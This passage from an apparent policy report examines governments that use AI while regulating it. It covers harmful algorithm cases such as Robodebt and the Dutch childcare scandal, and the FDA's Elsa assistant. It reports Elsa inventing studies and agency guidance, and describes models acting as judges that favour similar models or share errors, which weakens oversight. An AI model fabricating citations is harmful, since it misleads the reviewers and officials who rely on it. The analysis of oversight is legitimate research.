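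The standard began as a voluntary scheme in 2021, and in February 2024 the government announced it would become mandatory for central departments. In November 2024, *The Guardian* reported that no ministry had published a record since then. The government released a batch of records within weeks. By January 2025, there were 33 in total, according to the Public Accounts Committee, which examines spending for the House of Commons. The committee warned that slow progress on transparency could undermine public trust.

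Thirty-three records is a low number for a government of this size. In late 2023, 37% of the 87 public bodies that answered a National Audit Office survey had already deployed AI. But departments don't have to record internal software, and they can withhold details that would endanger security or help people cheat the system. Nobody outside government knows how many tools the rule covers, so outsiders can't calculate what share of the required records is missing.

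The timing suggests that public attention made a difference. If a shortage of staff had been the only thing keeping departments from writing the records, a newspaper story would not have fixed it. This fits the multitask theory, which predicts that agencies will do more of a neglected task once someone starts counting it. But departments were probably already preparing some of the records before the story appeared.

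Britain's register is weaker than the EU's in one respect. It rests on government policy rather than statute, and a missing record does not make it unlawful to use a tool. Under EU rules, a public authority may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the database.

### Other reasons for exemptions and missed duties

Secrecy can protect the public as well as officials. If a tax office published the exact signals that trigger an audit, fraudsters would learn to avoid them. A kidnapper who knew which cameras could recognize faces might take another route. These are good reasons to withhold operational details, but they rarely justify hiding that a system exists, and they do not justify preventing outside inspectors from examining it.

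The EU's closed register handles secrecy better than its national security exclusion does, because the register hides information from the public while letting regulators see it. The exclusion removes oversight by the Act's regulators altogether. National courts and intelligence watchdogs may still oversee the excluded systems, but how well they do so depends on the country.

Governments can also point out that public law already binds them. An American agency that cuts off someone's benefits generally has to give notice, explain its reasons and offer a hearing. Citizens can request its records, and courts can strike down arbitrary decisions. Most private companies have no such duties toward the people they turn away. Comparing only AI laws therefore makes the state look less constrained than it is. A lighter AI rule for an agency could be reasonable if older law already provided the same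 protections.

The right to a hearing offers more protection against visible decisions than hidden ones. A person who receives a refusal letter can appeal, but people may never learn that software picked them out for extra scrutiny. A hearing is therefore a poor substitute for public registers and impact assessments, which exist partly to reveal hidden uses and repeated errors.

A shortage of staff is probably the most common innocent reason public bodies miss their duties. In the British audit office's survey, 70% of public bodies described a lack of skills as a barrier to using AI. The Public Accounts Committee found that about half of the digital and data jobs the civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled. A department without enough specialists will struggle to test its systems or even describe them accurately.

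A shortage of specialists should slow the adoption of AI as well as the assessment of its risks, but American agencies kept adding AI uses in 2025 while much of the risk information was missing. They evidently had enough people to start projects, or enough money to hire contractors. Deploying a commercial chatbot may take less expertise than assessing a system that decides on benefits, so the two jobs are not exactly comparable. Still, when an agency has too few specialists for both, its managers choose which one to leave undone, and the incentives created by regulating AI while using it can affect that choice.

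Budgets would help show whether a shortage of specialists explains an agency's missing assessments. If the agency gained more specialists and caught up, lack of staff was probably the main problem. If it instead assigned nearly all of them to new AI projects, the shortage would no longer explain the missing assessments. The inventories do not record how many people work on each task, but an auditor with access to the agency could find out.

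## Cases in which government algorithms harmed people

Outside investigators have had this kind of access to a few government systems, usually after the systems had done serious damage. The most thorough investigation was of Robodebt, an Australian scheme that used an automated calculation to claim that welfare recipients owed the government money. A Royal Commission, the country's most powerful form of public inquiry, heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents before it reported in July 2023. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview.

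### How Robodebt created debts

Australia bases each fortnight's income support on what a person earned in that fortnight. Tax records show earnings over longer periods, often a whole year. Robodebt compared tax records with the earnings people had reported. If the two did not match and the person did not explain why, the software spread the earnings in the tax record evenly over the period they covered. It then recalculated each benefit payment as if the person had earned the average amount every fortnight.

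Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, then loses her job and receives benefits for the other 13, when she earns nothing. In this simplified example, benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar a recipient earns above A$100 a fortnight.

- She earned A$13,000, which averages A$500 over 26 fortnights.
- The software assumes she earned A$500 in each fortnight on benefits, A$400 over the limit.
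- It concludes that the government overpaid her by A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in total.
- A 10% penalty brings the bill to A$2,860.

She actually owes nothing. Averaging works only for people with steady earnings. It suits students particularly badly because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, according to The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

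The government had compared the same records for years, but only to find cases worth investigating. Staff reviewed about 20,000 cases a year and could ask employers for details. From September 2016, Robodebt sent 20,000 notices a week and left recipients to disprove the debts, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department had told people on its website to keep payslips for six months. Many notices went to old addresses. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those the online system had processed.

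Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later said that Robodebt had raised A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against about 526,000 people, according to the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and canceled the unpaid debts. Two mothers told the Royal Commission that their sons had died by suicide after receiving Robodebt demands.

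### What officials knew

The Department of Human Services (DHS) designed and ran Robodebt, while the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for welfare policy. In late 2014, DSS lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, DHS told ministers that DSS had advised that the law would have to change. But the proposal that went to Cabinet the next month did not mention averaging and wrongly said no new law was needed. The government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt.

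The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, Australia's federal corruption watchdog. The watchdog's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that in 2015 a general manager at DHS deliberately misled DSS officials about averaging, and that in 2017 a deputy secretary at DSS misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. It cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister. The watchdog did not refer the two officials to prosecutors because their key admissions are inadmissible in a criminal trial. All investigations arising from the Royal Commission are now over, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026).

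The watchdog's report includes unusually direct evidence of motive. In late 2015, when the government wanted to extend the scheme to more years, a colleague asked the deputy secretary whether DSS should raise concerns with the minister. By her own account, she said no because "the Government wants to do it". The watchdog concluded that the colleague was asking whether a new law was needed. The deputy secretary's lawyers disputed this and said she believed at the time that DHS had dropped averaging.

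In the exchange, an official comes close to giving the government's stake as a reason for not enforcing the law. But she cited ministers' wishes, and nothing suggests that she cared about the software itself. The Royal Commission likewise described public servants trying "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". This evidence fits the theory that agencies follow political instructions at least as well as it fits the multitask theory.

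Incompetence also played a part. The watchdog blamed a rushed timetable and the DHS compliance branch's "profound ignorance" of welfare law. The Royal Commission found that Morrison had failed in his responsibility to ensure Cabinet was properly informed, but the watchdog replied that ministers had to rely on their departments' assurances, since Robodebt was part of one of 51 proposals in his portfolio's budget submission. The watchdog thought competent, independent legal advice would very likely have stopped the scheme going ahead as proposed.

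### How Robodebt ended

By January 2017, newspapers had published many stories about false debts, and the main federation of welfare charities had explained to the government why averaging was inaccurate. Ministers defended the scheme, and the government's media campaign singled out some of the recipients who had complained.

The Ombudsman began investigating that month. He had no stake in Robodebt, but he depended on the two departments for information. DSS first gave him a new legal opinion that supported averaging. When he pressed for earlier advice, it handed over the 2014 warning with a false explanation of why the warning no longer applied. DHS staff contributed a good deal to his report, which concluded in April 2017 that the system's rules reflected the law. Ministers then cited the report as proof that Robodebt was legal, so the investigation probably made the scheme harder to stop.

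Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, repeatedly ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. DHS corrected the debts in those cases but kept using averaging for everyone else. Few people noticed because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. In August 2018, an outside law firm sent DSS a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, but the department never had it finalized.

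Two lawsuits in 2019 finally changed the government's position. In the first, DHS recalculated the woman's debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. DHS did not consult the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, until the case made a ruling likely. The Solicitor-General advised in September that averaging alone could not establish a debt. This advice helped end Robodebt, and the government stopped relying solely on averaging in November, shortly before it formally settled the second case.

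That was more than four years after the first pilots and almost three years after the errors became public. Compensation is taking longer. In June 2026, the Federal Court approved A$475 million on top of the roughly A$112 million that claimants received in 2022. SBS reports that about 125,000 people registered for the new settlement. Those who choose an individual assessment will have to wait until at least mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

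Robodebt also lost money. It was supposed to save A$4.7 billion but saved only A$406 million and cost A$971 million, according to AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*. The government was therefore protecting expected savings that it had promised voters, but most of those savings never materialized. Measuring them better might have ended the scheme sooner, even if nobody had counted the harm.

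### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

During the 2010s, the Dutch tax office wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros per family. An early estimate put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, and the government later recognized more.

From 2013, a risk-scoring model helped the office decide which applications to check. The model learned from past applications which features tended to accompany errors, and officials reviewed the new applications with the highest scores. A high score did not itself cancel a benefit, but if officials found a problem, even a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, they could reclaim a full year's benefit because the office interpreted the law as granting either the whole benefit or none. That interpretation caused most of the financial harm, and the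 model influenced which families suffered it.

One of the office's criteria was discriminatory. According to Enforcement Tracker, a database of European privacy fines, the office used data on dual nationality to assess applications, look for organized fraud and classify risks automatically. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found that none of these purposes required the data, which the office should have deleted in January 2014. According to *Methods used by Dutch Tax Administration unlawful and discriminatory*, the office still had about 1.4 million people registered as dual nationals in May 2018. The authority's chairman says in IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* that "unlawful processing with an algorithm has violated the right to non-discrimination".

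The authority fined the office €2.75 million in December 2021. It considered the breach so severe that it set aside its policy of limiting such fines to €1 million, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch tax authority handed record fine for discriminatory data processing*. The €3.7 million fine of 2022 was for the office's separate fraud blacklist. That list included some of the parents, but also people who had never claimed childcare benefits (DutchNews, 2022).

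AP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reports that the blacklist contained 270,000 people, so the fine came to less than €14 per person. According to *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’*, a summary from the EDPB, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, many of the entries were wrong and the office failed to involve its own privacy supervisor early on. In December 2020, the government promised to pay each wronged parent at least €30,000, a far more expensive commitment than either fine.

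People inside the tax office knew about the problem years earlier. In 2017, one of its lawyers wrote in a memo that the office had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act on it. That same year, the national ombudsman criticized the office's treatment of the group. The highest administrative court still accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. A lawyer for the parents, journalists and two members of parliament kept raising the issue, and the government resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary inquiry.

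The tax office belonged to the finance ministry, which had an interest in recovering money. But politicians from many parties had demanded a crackdown after a benefit fraud scandal in 2013, so the ministry was also doing what parliament wanted. The data protection authority was independent, but it did not impose its first fine until almost eight years after the office should have deleted the data.

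### Two systems that courts stopped

Another Dutch system, SyRI, combined data from public bodies, such as work, tax, benefits and housing records, to flag people who might be committing fraud. Cities used it in poor neighborhoods. The social affairs ministry ran SyRI and had drafted the law governing it, despite objections from the government's legal advisers and the data protection authority.

Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two writers sued the Dutch government over SyRI, its risk-scoring system. In February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that the law authorizing SyRI, which had been in effect for about five years, violated the right to private life. The government had kept the risk model secret, so the court could not check how it worked. The court did not ban risk scoring in general, and it did not count how many people SyRI had wrongly flagged or how much money they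 had lost.

The harm to individuals was much clearer in Arkansas. In 2016, the state replaced nurses' judgment with an algorithm to set how many hours of home care disabled people would receive under Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. The Center for Progressive Reform's *AI as 'Arbitrary' Intelligence* describes an amputee who lost hours of care because the algorithm recorded no "foot problems". It also reports that the algorithm harmed nearly half of the state's Medicaid recipients, but this must refer to recipients of home care, since the algorithm assessed only them.

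The state agency that ran the algorithm also set the rules for home care and managed its budget. Legal aid lawyers sued on behalf of patients, and the litigation uncovered mistakes in the software, including in how it handled cerebral palsy. In 2018, a judge stopped the state from using the method because officials had adopted it without properly notifying the public.

Both courts therefore ruled on secrecy or procedure and did not have to decide how accurate the system was. This made the cases easier to win, but it also means an agency could follow the right procedure and still introduce an inaccurate system.

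### Poland, Canada and Finland

The three cases Kuziemski and Misuraca studied contain less evidence of harm. From 2014, Polish job centers used a computerized questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. According to the summary of the study in Université Laval's *Les effets de l’IA sur la gouvernance du secteur public*, the system in effect classified citizens as good or bad investments.

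*Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* (Gur, Hameiri and Maaravi, 2024), citing Kuziemski and Misuraca, reports that the clerks who were supposed to review the results questioned fewer than 1% of them. The software was therefore making nearly all the decisions. This could be a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, which researchers have tested more directly in experiments. The clerks may also have agreed with the results or had no time to challenge them. It is impossible to say how many they should have questioned without knowing how many results were wrong.

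The labor ministry was responsible for both the system and its rules. A campaign group, Panoptykon, publicized how the scoring worked, and the country's human rights commissioner challenged it. In 2018, the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament, not the ministry, should have specified what data the system could use. The government abolished the system in 2019.

Canada tested a system that evaluated immigration applications, made recommendations and noted possible red flags. Kuziemski and Misuraca were concerned that such a tool helps decide who may join the political community. They also worried that Finland's digital services would centralize sensitive data about citizens. Neither case includes a count of people harmed or money lost, so both are better evidence of risk than of actual harm.

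*Governing Ethical AI Transformation* (Leikas, Johri and colleagues, 2022) examined the ethics of AuroraAI, Finland's national AI program at the time, which aimed to tailor public services to people's circumstances. The research team included employees of the finance ministry and the state's digital services agency. Insiders understand such a program better than most outsiders, but they have more reason to want it to succeed.

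### Simple rules and an older error

Most of these systems were not advanced AI. Robodebt's central calculation was a division, and the Polish and Arkansas systems applied rules that people had written. These cases are still relevant because governments defend a system for the savings they expect and the promises they have made, however the software works. Officials failed to correct Robodebt's mistake for years even though anyone could have demonstrated it with a calculator. They may find it even harder to notice or admit a mistake in a machine-learning model whose decisions nobody can explain.

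Machine learning might also have avoided Robodebt's mistake, since a decent model would learn that casual workers have irregular earnings. The cases therefore can't show whether newer AI would do more or less harm. But they show a risk in regulating only AI. The EU's AI Act is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so it might not cover a European system like Robodebt.

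A second Australian error helps separate the effects of automation from those of government self-interest. When officials reviewed benefits, they often spread pay across two or more benefit fortnights in ways the law did not permit, a practice called "income apportionment". Klapdor's *Miscalculation* reports an official estimate that it could affect 5.3 million debts, held by 2.9 million people and worth A$4.3 billion. The practice goes back to at least 1991, and officials have been unable to find out how it began. In one of Klapdor's examples, it creates a debt of A$62.70 over four weeks.

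Income apportionment began long before Robodebt and may have relied much more on staff. Governments can therefore make enormous errors without sophisticated software, and automation is not to blame for everything that went wrong in Robodebt. Automation did spread the harm faster, which may have helped people notice it. Robodebt caused a public outcry within months of its full launch, while apportionment went on for almost 30 years.

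The agencies learned of the apportionment problem after questions at a Senate hearing in October 2020 and several tribunal decisions in early 2021. The public learned of it from the Ombudsman in August 2023, and the government paused recovery of the affected debts that October. In August 2025, the government proposed the rules on what it owed people for miscalculating their debts, announcing payments of up to A$600 and a law to provide "legal clarity to the historical practice".

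### Who corrected the errors

In every case where someone forced a change, the pressure came mainly from outside the agency responsible.

| System | Body with both roles | Who forced a change | Time in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Department of Social Services | Legal aid lawyers and the Federal Court | About 4 years |
| Dutch nationality data | Finance ministry | Parents' lawyer, journalists and members of parliament | At least 4 years after the deletion date |
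| SyRI | Social affairs ministry | Campaigners and a court | About 5 years |
| Arkansas home care | State human services agency | Legal aid lawyers and a court | About 2 years |
| Polish profiling | Labor ministry | Campaigners, the human rights commissioner and a court | About 5 years |
| Income apportionment | Department of Social Services | Senators and a tribunal | Almost 30 years |

This pattern partly reflects how people choose cases to study. If an agency finds a faulty system and quietly fixes it, there is no scandal, lawsuit or public inquiry. Systems that work well attract even less attention, and some harmful ones may still be undiscovered. The cases therefore cannot show how often government algorithms fail or how often agencies correct themselves. Kuziemski and Misuraca's work suggests that agencies' own reports would not answer these questions either, since governments rely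 heavily on interviews and surveys of their own staff to judge whether an innovation has worked.

In both Robodebt and the Dutch scandal, staff lawyers identified a serious problem years before the government fixed it, so a lack of knowledge can't fully explain why the failures persisted. Independent oversight wasn't enough to stop them either. Australia's Ombudsman and the Dutch administrative court had no stake in the savings, but the Ombudsman relied on misleading information from the departments, and the court accepted the tax office's harsh reading of the law.

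Australia has since changed how proposals reach Cabinet and how departments respond to the Ombudsman. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper causes of harm from automated decisions.

It is also hard to say whether companies would have behaved better, because these systems, unlike the public power plants in the pollution study, have no close private counterparts. Companies may look better partly because they rarely have to hand over hundreds of thousands of documents to a public inquiry, so the public sees fewer of their mistakes.

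The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the welfare agency adopt the guidelines that Australian regulators had written for debt collectors and creditors. It also recommended restoring a six-year limit on court action over welfare debts, because it saw no reason to treat welfare recipients differently from other debtors. Parliament had repealed the limit in 2016, while Robodebt was expanding, which gave the government more time to pursue its debtors than an ordinary creditor had. The repeal was part of the Budget Savings (Omnibus) Act and was almost certainly meant to save money, but it applied to debts that staff had calculated by hand as well as to Robodebt's.

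## Regulators that rely on AI to do their work

Australia's Ombudsman failed to stop Robodebt partly because he relied on information from the departments he was investigating. Regulators can come to rely on AI in a similar way. A regulator that cannot get through its work without AI may be reluctant to restrict it, even if no company has lobbied for leniency and no minister expects savings.

### How dependence develops

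The argument has four steps:

1. A regulator has more work than its staff can handle, so it adopts AI.
2. It cuts staff or stops hiring, because fewer people can now do the same work. Those who remain get less practice at working without AI.
3. Going back becomes expensive, since the regulator would have to recruit and train people while its backlog grew.
4. A strict finding against the technology would now disrupt the regulator itself, so it has a reason to hesitate.

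Suppose an agency has 100 reviewers who each assess 10 applications a year, 1,000 in total. An AI assistant raises this to 16 each, so the agency keeps 63 reviewers and lets the others go. If it later has to stop using the assistant, the 63 can assess only 630 applications a year, leaving a backlog of 370 after the first year. An agency that kept all 100 and used the extra time for more thorough checks could switch the assistant off without a backlog, provided its reviewers had stayed in practice. In this example, the dependence comes more from cutting staff than from adopting AI.

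The fourth step also requires an overlap between what the regulator uses and what it regulates. The conflict arises when a product under review runs on the same model as the regulator's tools, or comes from the same company. A meat inspectorate that relies on a chatbot therefore has no reason to go easy on a slaughterhouse. A regulator that could switch to a rival model might still act against one supplier, but it would find it much harder to work under a rule restricting all such models.

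### The FDA's assistant

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) both regulates and uses AI. It decides which drugs and medical devices companies may sell in the United States, and its list of authorized devices that use AI had 1,614 entries by September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. In June 2025 the agency gave its staff Elsa, an assistant that runs on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The FDA said Elsa would help everyone from scientific reviewers to investigators.

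The FDA lost staff before it turned to AI. *After Staff Layoffs, FDA Says It Will Use AI* (KFF Health News, 2025) reports that the agency announced a plan after the layoffs to use AI to "radically increase efficiency" in deciding on new drugs and devices. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency was still recovering from the departures. Elsa therefore didn't cause the shortage, but an agency with fewer people to fall back on can still become dependent on AI, and filling the vacancies would make the FDA less so.

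Staff took up Elsa quickly, with about 6,000 using it each week by late June 2025, according to *FDA* (2025), a report from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The report also quoted Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, who said a reviewer had told him that two to three days of work now took six minutes. Most uses that officials describe are more modest, such as finding studies and summarizing meetings. Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official who worked on AI policy, told BioPharma Dive in July 2026 that she doesn't believe Elsa makes final decisions. She also said the agency was still not open enough about how it uses AI.

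Elsa has made serious errors. Of six current and former FDA employees CNN interviewed in July 2025, three had found Elsa helpful for tasks like taking meeting notes, but three said it made up studies, according to Gizmodo's *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*. In NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’*, a reviewer described Elsa quoting nonexistent FDA guidance so believably that colleagues searched the agency's network for it. The reviewer stopped using Elsa for letters to drug companies that cite guidance.

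A month earlier, Jeremy Walsh, the FDA's chief AI officer at the time, had said that Elsa "can't hallucinate", or invent facts. He then told RAPS that this applied only when staff used Elsa with a document library and it had to cite its sources. Without a library, he said, it could hallucinate like any other language model. Requiring citations makes answers easier to check, but a model can still misdescribe the document it cites.

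These accounts come from a handful of mostly anonymous employees who used early versions. They do not show how often Elsa was wrong, or whether it made more mistakes than tired reviewers do.

The FDA's main safeguard is having its experts check the output. But one employee told CNN, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable," according to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system*. Reviewers save less time if they check everything, and a short-staffed agency has the least time for checking. If a task really did shrink from two days to six minutes, the reviewer can't have spent long on the sources.

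### Replacing Claude with Gemini

Elsa originally ran on Claude, a model made by Anthropic. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products because the company would not drop its limits on military use, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. The order was an unplanned test of how hard it is for a regulator to lose its AI supplier.

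Three days later, the FDA's parent department told staff to stop using Claude. According to an internal FDA notice, Google's Gemini would become Elsa's main model. An FDA employee quoted in NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude* said there was "no substitute" for Claude in serious scientific work. The agency had spent a year training reviewers to use Claude, and the employee said the change would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts".

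Chew and Yang (2026), in *FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini*, explain why the switch required more than replacing the model. Elsa searches the FDA's documents, selects relevant passages and passes them to the model with instructions that its builders had tuned to Claude, so engineers would have to rework and retest the whole sequence. Chew and Yang also warned that if Claude analyzed one part of an application and Gemini another, inconsistencies could help someone challenge the FDA's decision in court. They advise companies that submit applications, so they have a professional interest in such risks, but their technical explanation is plausible.

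The FDA made the change faster than the employee's comment might suggest. On May 6, less than ten weeks after Trump's order, it announced Elsa 4.0, which runs in Google's cloud. The agency was therefore still able to leave Anthropic, though the speed of the change doesn't show how good the replacement is. TechRadar's *Anthropic's Claude models are no longer available* reports that the State Department, which also dropped Claude, moved its internal chatbot to an older OpenAI model whose information stopped at May 2024.

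The switch is also weak evidence of whether the FDA could work without AI, because it replaced one model with another. Doing without AI may now be harder because Elsa is being connected to the agency's data. In 2025, Elsa had no access to the agency's files. The reviewer told NOTUS that the FDA "does not want to let the Anthropic engineers see our files", and that this made the tool less useful. In 2026, the FDA combined more than 40 sources of data on applications and submissions into one platform and began connecting it to Elsa. Walsh said that staff used to bring data to Elsa, but "now, Elsa sits on top of our data". This should save reviewers a lot of copying.

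The FDA also regulates Google, because it clears medical features on the company's smartwatches. Robert Califf, who led the FDA until 2025, told NOTUS that partnerships with technology companies could create "very adverse" conflicts of interest. He felt that such concerns had kept the agency from taking full advantage of AI while he was in charge. He now supports wider use, with safeguards against favoritism.

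### Drafting rules at the Transportation Department

The US Department of Transportation planned to use AI to write regulations. In December 2025, more than 100 employees watched a demonstration in which Gemini drafted a proposed rule. The presenter said the model could do 80% to 90% of the work, according to one person who attended. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department had already used AI to draft a still-unpublished Federal Aviation Administration rule.

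The department's top lawyer, Gregory Zerzan, wanted rules to go from an idea to a complete draft in 30 days, and thought Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to produce one. "We don't even need a very good rule", he said, according to meeting notes. "We want good enough." One employee recalled that the document from the demonstration appeared to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, which is the legally binding part of a rule.

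Under the presenter's plan, staff would catch the model's mistakes. But since Trump returned to office, the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to "having a high school intern that's doing your rulemaking". Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, thought trying such tools made sense if officials were very skeptical of the results.

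A published rule gets more outside scrutiny than Elsa's summaries do. The public can comment on the proposal, and a court can strike down the final version if the agency didn't reach it through reasoned decision-making. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) describes concern that AI will make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. Former federal officials have warned that courts may overturn rules for this reason, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (SEJ, 2026). If so, litigation could cancel out the time that agencies save by relying too heavily on AI for drafting.

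The department also regulates the safety of driverless cars, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns the robotaxi company Waymo. Nothing in ProPublica's reporting suggests that Gemini has drafted rules for driverless cars. If Gemini did draft such rules, officials would have to check for omissions and assumptions that favored Waymo, as well as ordinary mistakes.

AI can also weaken regulation by making rules easier to repeal. In 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk, proposed using AI to help eliminate half of all federal regulations. The motive was political opposition to the rules, not a desire to protect the government's access to AI.

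### Choosing whom to investigate

Regulators also use AI to decide where to look for violations. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024) examined this practice for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that recommends improvements to agency procedures. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, uses machine learning to find suspicious filings and possible insider trading. The Environmental Protection Agency was experimenting with software to help choose which facilities to inspect.

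No agency can inspect every facility, and a good model may choose which ones to inspect better than habit or a random draw would. Inspectors soon discover the mistake when the model sends them to a clean factory, but a polluting factory that it ranks too low goes unnoticed because nobody inspects it. If the agency then trains the next version on the violations its inspectors found, the model may keep sending them to the same places. Inspecting some facilities at random would help reveal the violations it misses.

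Karanicolas thought that agencies might need AI because the companies they regulate are becoming more sophisticated. But he considered it inadequate simply to have a person review the software's output before a decision is made, since "human review of automated decisions is not always meaningful". He advised agencies to consider what they give up by relying on AI and to be willing to retire systems that don't deliver adequate results. An agency that has already cut the staff who used to do the work will find that advice hard to follow.

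Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the US Department of Agriculture, said staffing and budget cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a person involved in AI's work (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He would let AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, work without a person only if they had minimal privileges and the department monitored them continuously. Speaking at the same event, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection wanted to keep humans involved. Rojas was describing one department's IT work rather than a policy for regulators, but his reasoning matches the first step of the dependence argument, in which an agency turns to AI because it has too few people for the work.

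### When the checker makes the same mistake

If a regulator checks an AI system with a similar model, both may miss the same faults, even if the regulator has plenty of staff and no stake in AI.

Suppose a company's products contain 1,000 faults, and its own AI check misses 100 of them. If the regulator's model also misses one fault in ten, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the company's model, only 10 faults get past both. If the two models have similar weaknesses, and the regulator's model misses half of the faults that the company's model missed, 50 get past both. The regulator's model could still miss only one fault in ten overall, so a general accuracy test might not reveal that it misses many of the same faults as the company's model.

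Language models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On questions with four options, chance alone would produce about a third. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies. Using a rival company's model may therefore help a regulator less than it expects. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues found that a model acting as a judge gives higher scores to models that resemble it.

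Government testers of AI use models to grade models. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI for the British government, publishes free testing software called Inspect. It can use a language model to mark answers, which saves people from reading thousands of them. When the institute released Inspect in 2024, the default marker was the model under test, so a tester in a hurry could end up having a model mark its own work. Testers can choose a different marker, and the default doesn't show what the institute does in its own tests.

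The FDA is less exposed to this problem in the devices it has authorized so far, because none of them uses a large language model. The problem could still arise in paperwork. If a drug company used Gemini to summarize its trial results, the summary might omit a side effect, and an FDA reviewer who used Gemini to check it might miss the omission. A reviewer who read the original data would have a better chance of finding it.

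### Depending on developers for access

Testing bodies also depend on developers for access to models. The UK institute relies on companies agreeing to let it test models before release, so a tester that publishes harsh findings might worry about getting the next model late or not at all.

The EU's AI Office has firmer powers over companies that make general-purpose AI models. Since August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, request access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate the model. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

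These powers make the office less dependent on companies' goodwill, but do less to reduce its dependence on their knowledge. Testers who receive the source code of an unfamiliar system may still need its developers to explain it. Outside experts can help, although many of the people who understand such systems best work or have worked for the companies that build them.

### How readily officials defer to AI

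Dependence would be less worrying if officials using AI still made up their own minds. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested this with three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants made a hypothetical personnel decision about teachers. They received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that pointed the opposite way. Automation bias would lead them to follow the algorithm more often than they followed an expert who gave the same advice.

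Neither the first experiment, with 605 people, nor the second, with 904, found automation bias. The second also tested "selective adherence", which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants did this to about the same degree whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again showed no sign of automation bias, and this time it showed no selective adherence either. The researchers ran it shortly after the childcare benefits scandal and suggested that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If they are right, the result may not last or apply in other countries.

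The comparison with an expert is fair, but people may trust both too much. It also covers only a single decision in an unfamiliar situation. The Polish clerks who questioned fewer than 1% of their software's results used it every day, under time pressure, and had to explain themselves if they disagreed with it. If dependence develops, it is probably under conditions like theirs.

A newer experiment, which used a language model and tested doctors instead of officials, found more deference. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave six cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course in using AI. Half of them saw advice from a language model that contained deliberate errors in three of the cases, while the others saw advice without those errors. All of the doctors were free to ignore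 the advice, but those who received the faulty version scored about 73%, compared with about 85% for the others.

The trial was small, and it does not show that the doctors would have done better without AI. It measured the harm from bad advice, which the benefits of good advice might outweigh in ordinary use. But the doctors had expertise and training, and the faulty advice still lowered their scores. That is a reason to be cautious about the FDA's assurance that training and expert judgment will catch Elsa's mistakes.

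### Whether reliance has softened any decision

In January 2026, seven months after it launched Elsa, the FDA relaxed some of its rules on medical AI. It updated its guidance on clinical decision support software, which gives doctors information or recommendations about their patients. *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices, CDS software* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes the change as an attempt to encourage the adoption of digital health products that use AI. Apart from the timing, little about this case fits the dependence argument.

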